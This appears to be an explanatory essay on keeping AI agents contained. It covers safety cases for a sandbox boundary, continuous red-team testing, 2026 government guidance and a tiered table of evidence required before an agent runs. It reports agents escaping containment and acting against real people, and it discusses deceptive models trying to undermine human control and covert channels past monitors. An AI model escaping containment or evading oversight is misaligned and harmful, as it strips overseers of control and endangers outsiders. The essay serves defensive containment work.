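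In 2024, the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for AI developers. At level 1, a developer can protect its model weights from amateurs. Level 5 is meant to stop even top-priority operations by the most capable states, whose expertise may be years ahead of public knowledge. The first revision of a detailed standard for level 5 concentrates on work that developers must plan years in advance, such as building facilities and buying hardware. A verified container that needed special processors would require similar planning.

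RAND's levels concern the theft of weights. A laboratory could protect its weights very well and still run an agent on other machines with an open internet connection, so a high RAND level is not evidence that the agent is contained.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* describes its three parts: a claim that people can evaluate, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Whoever writes the case can divide a large claim into smaller ones.

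The company might claim that, for the next three months, only package requests, packages and approved repairs will cross the boundary of its container. It could support this with four smaller claims:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot get from its virtual machine to the host | A proof about the kernel, with escape tests on the actual hardware |
| The package server has no internet connection | An inspection, and automatic attempts to connect |
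| An alarm stops the agent if it breaks through a layer | Drills with staged escapes |
| Programmers reject harmful repairs | Trials in which some repairs contain planted faults |

The company would also have to argue that these claims are enough by explaining why nothing else could cross the boundary. A reviewer might point out that the list omits covert channels, or that one administrator controls both the host and the alarm. The company can use proof where practical and tests elsewhere, and the reviewer can see which claims have the weakest support.

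According to the Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework called for a safety case of this general kind, meant to show that a deceptive model would pose a low enough risk for deployment even if it tried to undermine human control. That condition prevents the developer from relying on the model's good behaviour. The institute found no public control plan from OpenAI or Meta at the time, though OpenAI published plans for containment and monitoring after its 2026 incident.

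A developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in a favourable conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside auditors with extensive access to non-public information, access that even the best current assessments lack. It also proposes AI Assurance Levels to make clear what a given audit can and cannot establish. For a container, auditors would need to inspect the actual network settings and incident logs, because a description of the intended design would not have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's tests.

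### Testing the rules continuously

Even good evidence goes out of date when somebody changes the container. OpenAI notes that security gaps often come from human error, or from several apparently unrelated changes made over days or weeks. It recommends that organisations continuously test their systems with a red team of AI agents, which would try to break the security rules that must always hold.

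The company could have such an agent try to reach a forbidden address every hour. If a programmer accidentally opened a connection, the agent would probably find it within about an hour, instead of months later. The company could use the same method to check that one agent cannot read another's files and that an agent cannot use its login to change the package server's settings.

Red-team agents can miss faults, so, as with any other test, finding none doesn't prove that none exist. The company can estimate how many the agents miss by planting faults for them to find. If they find 45 out of 50, they probably miss about 10% of similar faults, though they may miss many more of an unfamiliar kind. The red-team agents also need to be contained, and if they use the same model as the agent they are testing, they may overlook the same faults it does.

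Continuous testing works well alongside proof, because people often change the settings that a proof assumes. Frequent tests can reveal that an assumption no longer holds.

### Rules now proposed for containment

In *The AI escape is a red herring*, Whiteley (2026) argues that the real problem after OpenAI's incident is that people cannot tell a good sandbox from a bad one. So far, the official responses have mostly offered advice rather than a way to measure that difference.

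In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which covers the training and testing of highly capable agents. Its ten voluntary practices include checking that monitors work, and verifying and strengthening containment before restarting agents after an incident. Australia's government has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

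The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its most dangerous hacking tests after its agents acted against real people. The institute then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. It resumed most of its testing around the beginning of October. These changes address what went wrong, but they don't by themselves show how often the new container would fail.

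Others want binding rules. *Out of Bounds*, an August 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls for enforceable containment standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another US proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each, with nuclear facilities and biological laboratories as models. The levels would cover loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies.

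### How much evidence is enough?

Graded rules make sense for containment because the acceptable rate of escape varies widely. An operator who can tolerate one escape in 1,000 runs needs about 3,000 realistic tests without an escape, which is often practical, while one who can tolerate only one in a million needs three million. If a single escape could cause irreversible harm, and the model is more capable than any tested before, no practical number of tests is enough.

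The table below is the author's synthesis and not an existing standard. Each row adds to the requirements above it.

| What an escape could cause | Example | Evidence required before the agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Damage that a backup can repair | A coding agent on a machine with no secrets | An up-to-date sandbox and a checked list of its connections |
| Loss of private data or harm to one organisation | An office agent with access to customers' files | Escape tests with a model at least as capable, and automatic checks after every change |
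| Attacks on outsiders | Hacking tests of a new frontier model | Separate tests of each layer, alarms that stop the agent automatically, continuous red-team testing, and a safety case that outsiders have reviewed |
| Lasting loss of control over a model | A model that can find zero-days and could run itself elsewhere | Proofs about the kernel or hypervisor and the gateway, with checks of every assumption on the real hardware |
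| Irreversible harm on a very large scale | A system far more capable than any that people have tested | Proof of the whole boundary down to machine code, strict limits on output, and evidence that people can use the output safely |

Developers cannot currently meet the requirements in the last row for a frontier model, so a system that belongs there should not run. The boundaries between the rows are matters of judgement, especially for a new model whose abilities nobody has measured. Its developers should start with the row for the worst harm it could plausibly cause and move up the table only when they have evidence that the danger is smaller.

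A developer who cannot produce the evidence for one row may be able to reduce the potential harm instead. Removing customers' files and working passwords from the machines an agent can reach takes much less work than proving a hypervisor correct.
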